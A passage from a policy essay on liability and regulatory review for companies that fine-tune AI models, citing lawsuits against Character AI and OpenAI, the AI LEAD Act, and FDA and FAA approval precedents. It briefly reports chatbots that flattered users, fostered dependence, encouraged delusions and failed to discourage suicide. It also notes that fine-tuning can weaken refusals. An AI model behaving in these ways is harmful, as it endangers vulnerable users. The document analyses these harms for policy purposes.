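Garcia alleged that the model underlying the Character AI app was invented and first built at Google, and that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, according to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* on Eric Goldman's blog. She also alleged that Google gave Character AI access to technical infrastructure essential to the app, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI chatbot a product*. Google argued that she hadn't identified any Google component in the app or shown that Google had substantially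 participated in integrating one.

In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) let the component claim proceed. It also accepted that the app could be a product for claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. This distinction is close to the European one between software and information, and is just as hard to apply when the alleged defect is a tendency to say harmful things.

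The ruling came at an early stage, when the court had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Google said it had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it". No jury decided the case. A filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had settled with all the defendants, who also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, Duffy reported for CNN. The terms were not immediately available.

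The case may not be a good guide for developers of open models, because Garcia alleged a close relationship between Google and Character Technologies, including active help with integration. A company that only publishes a model has a much stronger defence. No court appears to have decided whether an adapter is a component, whether training one substantially alters the base model, or whether releasing a model under an open licence counts as participating in what others build.

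### OpenAI and the AI LEAD Act

OpenAI trains and tunes its own models, so the lawsuits against it concern the chatbot's design more than how to divide blame between companies. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different age groups.

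If the cases reach trial, OpenAI may have to explain how it weighed user approval against safety when it trained the models. But the states can win by showing that safety claims were misleading, without proving which training step caused the behaviour. A private suit addresses tuning more directly. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that it designed GPT-4o in ways that fostered psychological dependence.

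The proposed AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would deal more directly with modifications. It would class AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. A company that deploys another developer's system could be liable as a developer if it caused the harm by substantially modifying the system or intentionally misusing it. That would fit D, which retuned a finished chatbot. B is harder to place because it published an adapter and never deployed anything. The customer would have to persuade a court that B was itself the developer of a product.

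### Moving the cost by contract

Open licences commonly provide software "as is" and exclude liability as far as the law allows. Some, such as Meta's licence for Llama 3, also require users to indemnify the developer if their use of the model leads to claims by other people. If A used a similar licence and the customer recovered €300,000 from A, A could demand the money from C.

Such terms determine which companies bear the cost. Under the European directive, neither they nor C's own terms of service can reduce what the injured customer receives, so a clause capping C's liability at the price of a subscription would not affect his claim.

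If C pays the customer, it may try to recover the money from B. But to protect small software companies, the EU lets them agree with a buyer in advance that the buyer won't seek repayment if their component is defective. If B qualifies and has such an agreement with C, C bears the whole loss. The customer loses nothing as long as C can pay, but B has less reason to test its adapter.

Any of these arrangements can fail if one of the parties goes bankrupt. Suppose the customer sues A because C has no money. A pays €300,000 and can't recover it from C, despite holding a valid indemnity. A large developer that might be liable for its users' products therefore has a reason to check who those users are. It can do this for customers of a paid service, but not for everyone who downloads an open model.

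The AI LEAD Act would restrict developers' use of contracts with deployers to waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. Without such a rule, the company with more bargaining power, often the developer of the original model, will usually write the terms.

### Whether liability can replace review

If companies have to pay for the harm they cause, they already have a reason to test their tuning. Suppose C can spend €20,000 on testing its chatbot and reduce the chance of a €300,000 accident from 10% to 1%. The expected saving is 9% of €300,000, or €27,000, which is more than the test costs, so C should run it even if no regulator requires it. C also knows its product and customers better than a regulator does.

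Supporters of this approach can also argue that liability leaves harmless modifications alone. A regulator reviewing adapters in advance would have to examine thousands that will never hurt anyone, whereas a court examines one only after an injury and can order disclosure of the relevant training data. Hacker and Holweg apply similar reasoning to a chatbot that gives factory workers outdated maintenance instructions from a document library. They would leave most such cases to tort law and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and add duties for model providers only when the consequences could be catastrophic.

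If only half of the victims could prove their claims in court, C's expected saving would fall to €13,500, and it would no longer pay to run the test. Europe's disclosure rules and presumptions reduce this problem for injuries within the directive, but they don't help with claims based only on fault. Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary repository of unmodified models, so that courts could check whether the original has the same flaw. A new law could presume that the original was to blame if its developer hadn't deposited it, unless the developer proved otherwise. This would help divide responsibility between A and B, but it would do little for flaws that arise only from the combination. A company that retunes every week would also have to keep its own old versions.

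A small company may also be unable to pay. If C has only €100,000, it can lose no more than that, so a test that costs €20,000 saves it only €9,000 on average. B may have even less. The law could require such companies to carry insurance, and an insurer would probably want test results before setting a price. But that would be a private form of advance review, and the insurer would have little reason to ask about harms nobody can sue over.

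Lawsuits are poorly suited to some of the most important effects of tuning. If an assistant makes millions of people slightly more certain of what they already believe, no single user can show a loss worth taking to court. A job applicant whom a biased system rejects may never learn of the bias. A model that helped someone cause a mass-casualty attack could create losses far beyond any company's assets. Attorneys general can sometimes sue on behalf of the public, as they have against OpenAI, but they usually act after the behaviour has affected many people.

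Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, consider clarifying tort law as an alternative to new regulation of companies that modify models. They see an advantage in how this would keep regulation narrow, but think it may not be enough. They recommend voluntary guidance for everyone and duties for the original developers to reduce the risks of later modifications. They would regulate modifiers directly only where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This fits the evidence on liability fairly well. The threat of a lawsuit should influence a solvent company like C, whose product can injure identifiable customers, but it gives a hobbyist little reason to test an adapter.

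Requiring companies to test each combination of model and adapter in advance would also give injured people a simpler claim in court against a company that skipped the test, because the European directive presumes a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule. Passing the test wouldn't protect the company from liability, since compliance is a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect.

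In the United States, federal approval of a product can prevent injured people from suing its maker. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that the FDA's premarket approval of a medical device blocks many state-law claims about the device's safety, although clearance through the less demanding 510(k) route generally doesn't. If Congress created a federal approval for tuning without saying whether it blocks such claims, companies would argue that an approved adapter had the same protection. If courts agreed, some injured people could have nobody to sue.

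## Designs for separate review and the objections to them

Lawmakers who wanted an approval for tuning would have to decide what the regulator examines and which company does the testing. The main designs are:

1. review of the finished model only
2. duties limited to the modification
3. advance approval of a tuning procedure
4. a reusable file for each component
5. approval of a tuning package for a named list of base models.

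### One pipeline and three models

Suppose a company makes a chatbot for people who have fallen behind on their debts. It tunes other developers' models with a pipeline of a written policy, 20,000 example conversations, 10,000 preference pairs and a DPO script. The preference pairs teach the chatbot not to suggest a new loan to someone who can't repay the old ones. The data doesn't mention suicide, because the company relies on the original developer's tuning to handle that subject.

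The company first tunes model X. It repeats the tuning when X's developer releases an update, and later switches to Y, an unrelated model from another laboratory. This example assumes these failure rates in test conversations.

| Model | Suggests a new loan: before tuning | After tuning | Misses a hint of suicide: before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Update of X | 20% | 2% | 3% | 12% |
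| Y | 50% | 8% | 3% | 4% |

The tuning shifts the log-odds of suggesting a loan by the same amount in all three models, but Y starts from a worse position and ends at 8%. On the update, the tuning also damages the model's handling of suicidal customers, which it barely affected in the original. If the regulator accepts failure rates of up to 5%, it should allow the chatbot on X and stop the other two. (Somebody has to choose the 5%, and every design leaves that problem open.)

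### Testing only the finished chatbot

Under the first design, an independent assessor tests the chatbot three times, once for each underlying model. Any competent assessor of a debt chatbot would ask it about loans, so Y fails. The assessor stops the update only if the tests include suicidal customers, and an assessor who hasn't seen the tuning data has no particular reason to suspect a gap there. The assessor also can't tell the company whether to complain to X's developer or change its own data.

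The United States applies a version of this design to the most advanced models. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to these models up to 30 days before release. Officials get the whole model, with the developer's tuning already in it.

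### Duties on the company that tunes

The EU's rules for general-purpose models follow the second design, but only above the one-third compute threshold, which the debt company wouldn't come near.

If a stricter law required the company to document every modification, however small, it would describe the same policy, data and script three times. The three documents would be nearly identical, even though only one of the three chatbots is acceptable.

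Hacker and Holweg would add their paired tests of the original and the modified model, in a scheme they call federated compliance. They also propose two tracks to replace the present choice between a provider's full duties and none. A company that makes a substantial modification would evaluate the risks before release, in proportion to the change. A company that makes a minor one would only analyse the likely consequences internally and keep records, with civil liability as a backstop. Hacker and Holweg generally class preference training as substantial, so the debt company would have to evaluate all three chatbots.

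The comparison would reveal the damage from the update, which raises the rate of missed hints of suicide from 3% to 12%, provided the shared tests cover such hints. It would be less helpful with Y, where loan suggestions fall from 50% to 8%. That looks like a great success for the tuning, but 8% is still above the limit. Paired tests measure only what the company changed, so the regulator also needs an absolute standard.

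Williams and colleagues consider more broadly which company should have the duties, assuming that governments will regulate the original developers in any case. Their case for direct duties on modifiers is that a regulator could then act against the company that made a dangerous change. Well-meaning companies would also know what the law requires of them, and the regulator could learn from a simple registration duty who is modifying what. However, the regime would expand to a large and varied group, and compliance costs weigh most heavily on start-ups. Many modifiers also lack the access to the underlying model that they would need to find a fault.

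The law could instead require the original developers to limit the risks of modification. They could monitor customers, restrict certain kinds of tuning, leave a safety margin in their own assessments and warn customers about changes that are likely to cause trouble. Many already do some of this. But the regulator might then be unable to act against a modifier directly, and a developer could set up a subsidiary to do tuning that the law forbids only the parent from doing. Developers might also protect themselves by banning modifications outright or storing customers' conversations for long periods.

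Voluntary guidance avoids new legislation and lets a government test requirements before imposing them, though small companies may ignore it. Tort law can deal with risks that nobody foresaw, but it develops slowly. Williams and colleagues propose that governments start with guidance and duties on the original developers, then watch for harm from modified models before deciding whether modifiers need duties too.

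The duties they sketch would apply only to a company that modifies an already regulated model and either knowingly alters its safeguards in a significant way or has other reasons to believe that the risk could have become unacceptable. The company would have to register and show either that its changes don't raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that it has added effective protection.

These duties probably wouldn't apply to the debt company when it tunes the update, because it hasn't knowingly changed the safeguards and has no reason to suspect the damage. X's developer has a better chance of finding the damage, because it could apply a few typical customer tunings before releasing the update and check whether the model still recognises a suicidal user. This supports placing duties on original developers, at least for general safeguards that many customers rely on. This approach wouldn't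 address Y's loan suggestions, which Y's developer has no reason to test.

### What the other company does in response

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) gives a further reason not to regulate the tuning company alone. In the simplest version of its mathematical model, a general-purpose developer brings a product to some level of safety, and a specialist (the tuning company) then raises it further. Each company's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue in a proportion agreed beforehand. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both, and the companies must comply or leave the market.

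Their worked example sets every cost and price parameter to 1. Suppose the companies also split the revenue equally.

| Minimum set by the regulator | Safety the developer adds | Safety the specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist's finished product | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
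| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the finished product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With a minimum of 0.49, the developer stops spending on safety because the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist stops at the minimum, so the product ends up slightly less safe than it was without the rule. A minimum just above 0.375 would reduce safety by a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak rule backfires in this way. A minimum above the level the market would have reached without it can't backfire.

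Rules on both companies can make the product safer and increase both companies' profits. The companies wouldn't choose this outcome on their own, because the specialist moves last and would gain by adding less safety than it had promised.

The result depends on assumptions that only partly fit tuning. It assumes that safety is a single number that the regulator can measure and customers reward, and that the specialist can add safety but never remove it, whereas real fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Laufer and colleagues find that the effect persists in a simulation where companies choose performance as well as safety, but they don't test it on real companies. The result is best read as a warning about incentives. If every debt chatbot had to pass a weak test of how it responds to suicidal customers, X's developer might spend less on that problem. Laufer argues in Fast Company Middle East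 that lawmakers should ask what they need from each company, and that debates about which single one is best placed to prevent harm miss the point.

### Approving the procedure in advance

The third design extends the FDA's predetermined change control plans to tuning in general. The regulator examines the debt company's pipeline together with the chatbot on X, and approves the data rules, training settings, tests and limits. The company then runs the tests itself after each planned change and releases any version that passes.

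If the plan covers updates of X, the outcome depends on a decision the regulator made before the update existed. A reviewer who read the preference pairs might have noticed that they contain nothing about suicide and added a test for it. The tests on X would not have shown the need for one, since the tuned model misses only 4% of cases. Without that test, the company releases the damaged chatbot while fully complying with its plan. Switching to Y would require a new application.

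This design therefore saves the most work when the company retunes the same model every month. The regulator's main risk is that it sees the results only after release.

### A file for each component

Under the fourth design, X's developer, Y's developer and the debt company each keep a file about their own component, like the master files that the FDA is considering for foundation models. Reviewers consult the files, but nobody approves a component by itself.

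Chae and colleagues propose a public version for openly released models, which they call a safety card. It records the model's lineage, including the exact base model, any later pretraining and any merging with other models. It also lists any models used to write its training examples, supply answers for it to imitate or judge its outputs. For each tuning step, the developer states whether the feedback came from people or a model and, if from a model, how much of it people checked. Benchmark scores are optional because Chae and colleagues think a model's origins matter more.

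The template would help with the update in a way the paper doesn't discuss. It includes a checklist for conversations about self-harm, with a question about whether the developer has tested them. A debt company filling in the card would see a question it hadn't thought to ask. But it could truthfully tick "No" and still release the chatbot.

Cards from the original developers would help less. The template warns that a model's safety properties apply only to that release, and tells anyone who modifies the model to repeat the safety evaluation. X's developer could therefore fill in its card fully without disclosing how the debt company's tuning affects the update. Chae and colleagues also accept that developers may disclose selectively, and suggest outside audits and checks by the platforms hosting the models.

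Hacker and Holweg want a voluntary registry of modified models, alongside their repository of unmodified originals. The debt company could learn of the damage before release if another company had already tuned the update, found the same damage and recorded it there. But companies have little commercial reason to be the first to publish such findings.

### A certificate with a list of models

Aviation has a closer precedent for the fifth design. A company that wants to modify an existing type of aircraft can apply to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a supplemental type certificate. The FAA's *Supplemental Type Certificates* explains that the certificate approves both the modification and how it affects the original design. The FAA therefore certifies a cockpit display as installed in a particular type of aircraft, rather than as safe in general.

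A standard supplemental type certificate covers a modification to aircraft under a single original design approval. With an approved model list, one certificate can cover several aircraft from different manufacturers. The FAA's *Approved Model List Supplemental Type Certificate (AML-STC)* (2013), which is still active, lets the applicant reuse a common set of design and test data. But the applicant must still show that the modification complies on every aircraft model listed, and supply further evidence wherever a new aircraft differs from those already approved.

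The FAA's earlier *Guidance for Approved Model List (AML) Supplemental Type Certificate (STC) Approval* (2005) sets out how to add an aircraft to the list when the modification is electronic equipment for small aeroplanes.

1. The applicant proposes the new aircraft model.
2. It puts the aircraft through a qualification process that it agreed with the FAA beforehand. The process records the assumptions behind the equipment's design and checks whether they hold for this aircraft.
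3. It revises the installation instructions and other documents where necessary.
4. It submits the evidence.
5. The FAA reviews the evidence and amends the list.
6. The FAA issues the new list.

One set of instructions may be enough for simple equipment that works largely by itself. If the equipment exchanges a lot of data with other systems, the applicant should try it out in each aircraft model.

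Lists can grow considerably. The FAA (2016) issued a list in July 2016 and added aircraft to it in each of four amendments by March 2019. The last amendment also added two limitations on the approval.

For the debt company, a regulator would certify the pipeline with X as the only model on the list, and the company would then propose adding the update. The qualification record should state the assumption that the underlying model already recognises suicidal customers. Testing that assumption on the untuned update would be misleading, because it misses only 3% of cases. The company would have to tune the update and test the result, as in the FAA's trial installations, to find that the tuned version misses 12%. The update would then stay off the list, as would Y because of its loan suggestions. If the company strengthened its preference data to fix Y, that would change the package, and the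 regulator may have to review X again.

A thorough assessment of finished chatbots could lead to the same conclusions. The list also gives testers a record of the assumptions behind the tuning, which they can use to decide what to test, and it lets the company reuse any evidence that doesn't depend on the model.

The FAA itself warns that approved lists may not suit systems that can directly control the aircraft, such as autopilots, which may need careful testing on each model regardless of the shared data. Preference training can affect every answer a chatbot gives, so it resembles an autopilot more than a radio. One of the FAA's reasons, that mechanics may have adjusted two aircraft of the same model differently, doesn't apply to language models, because copies of a model have identical parameters. Still, a regulator should expect the broad tuning behind a general assistant to need full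 testing on every base model, so a list would save paperwork but little testing. A list could save more testing for a narrow adapter, such as one that only changes the format of invoices, if tests confirmed that the adapter's effects were equally narrow.

The FAA also has a rule that would suit tuning suppliers. Equipment makers sometimes cite, as their only evidence, the number of a certificate obtained by an aircraft manufacturer that bought their equipment. The FAA doesn't accept this and requires them to submit the underlying data. Likewise, a supplier of adapters shouldn't be able to add a base model to its list just because a customer's chatbot passed a review.

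### Where the combination ends

The strongest objection to separate review is that safety depends on the combination of base model and tuning. Domingues and colleagues' results suggest this, because the same data affected their models very differently. A list of tested pairings addresses the objection, as does any design that ends with a test of the finished model, but a general certificate for "safe tuning" does not address it well.

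The objection also applies once a pairing is on the list. If 50 banks license the debt chatbot and each adds its own instructions and documents, the regulator has seen none of the 50 resulting combinations. A partial reply is to limit what the certificate covers, as in aviation. The FAA expects installation instructions to state which other equipment a new system may connect to, and the instructions can also name equipment that is specifically not approved. A tuning certificate could likewise cover certain kinds of system prompts and exclude, say, a connection that lets the chatbot apply for loans. A bank that went outside those conditions would have to test the result itself.

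### Values taught before the tuning stage

A second objection is that if a law covered only post-training, developers could avoid it by teaching values late in pretraining, as Tice and colleagues did. A developer might do so for sound technical reasons, with no intention of evading the law.

The law could instead cover any data a developer selects or writes to shape behaviour, whatever the stage. Chae and colleagues' card would capture part of this, since it already asks about later pretraining and synthetic data. But purpose is hard to prove, because a developer that adds thousands of philosophy books may want better reasoning, better values or both. A company that starts from someone else's open model also can't disclose choices it never knew about. The objection therefore weakens any scheme that relies on inspecting the tuning materials, but barely affects one that tests the finished model.

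### The number of modifiers

Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Not all of them fine-tune models, but if 18,000 did so four times a year and each round took a reviewer two days, the regulator would need about 650 full-time reviewers for that one service.

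The usual reply is to review only the risky cases. If a filter selected 2% of the rounds, 13 reviewers would be enough. Regulators could also exempt small companies from most of the procedure. Hacker and Holweg would let small companies that customise ready-made models rely on codes of conduct, documentation templates and a structured look at possible consequences, but would leave their liability unchanged.

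But a filter has to identify dangerous tuning before anyone has tested it. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets weakened a model's safety training. A company that did this unintentionally wouldn't know it had altered any safeguards, so it wouldn't register. Filtering by use may work better, because a company knows its customers are in debt or ill even when it doesn't know how tuning has changed its model. But filtering by use would miss dangerous general-purpose modifications, which is a reason to combine it with duties on the original developers.

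### Open weights

Anyone can download an open model and secretly tune it at home. A regulator can still oversee companies that sell the tuned model, as medical device and product safety regulators do with sellers. It can also require hosting platforms to remove dangerous files. Neither measure stops a criminal who keeps the tuned model for private use.

Licences give developers limited control over how others use their models. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which leave little or no legal room to prohibit particular uses. Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. They propose a version of the Apache licence with such a policy attached. This could give developers a legal claim against a company that breaks the terms, but developers have few ways to detect a breach when others run the model.

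*The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a legal analysis of the EU's rules, concludes that their scope may create loopholes for open-source models and for fine-tuning along the supply chain. Williams and colleagues point out that many possible duties on original developers, such as monitoring customers, are impractical once the parameters are public. That leaves the developer's own assessment before release, so the useful review for the worst misuse takes place before any separate tuning has been done.

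### Updates that outrun approval

The FAA's list changed four times in 32 months. Cursor released Composer 2.5 about two months after Composer 2, and many companies retune more often. If a review took 90 days, developers would regularly replace a model before it was approved. Delay can also prolong harm, since having to wait for permission would have kept OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update in use for longer.

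A regulator can deal with such an emergency by always allowing a return to a version it has already approved. It could approve the procedure for routine retuning in advance and reserve full review for a new base model or purpose. The FAA similarly often lets certificate holders handle minor changes through their own accepted procedures, but requires approval for major changes, such as adding an aircraft model. It also warns that a software revision to approved equipment can have unintended consequences, such as new alerts that crews need training to recognise.

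Someone still has to decide which updates are minor, and the amount of data or compute used in tuning is a poor guide. A company could instead sort updates by how much they change the model's results on a fixed set of tests. Every release would then go through the same tests, which is feasible even for weekly updates if most of the tests are automated. OpenAI's April update might still have been classed as minor, because none of the tests OpenAI ran before release measured flattery.
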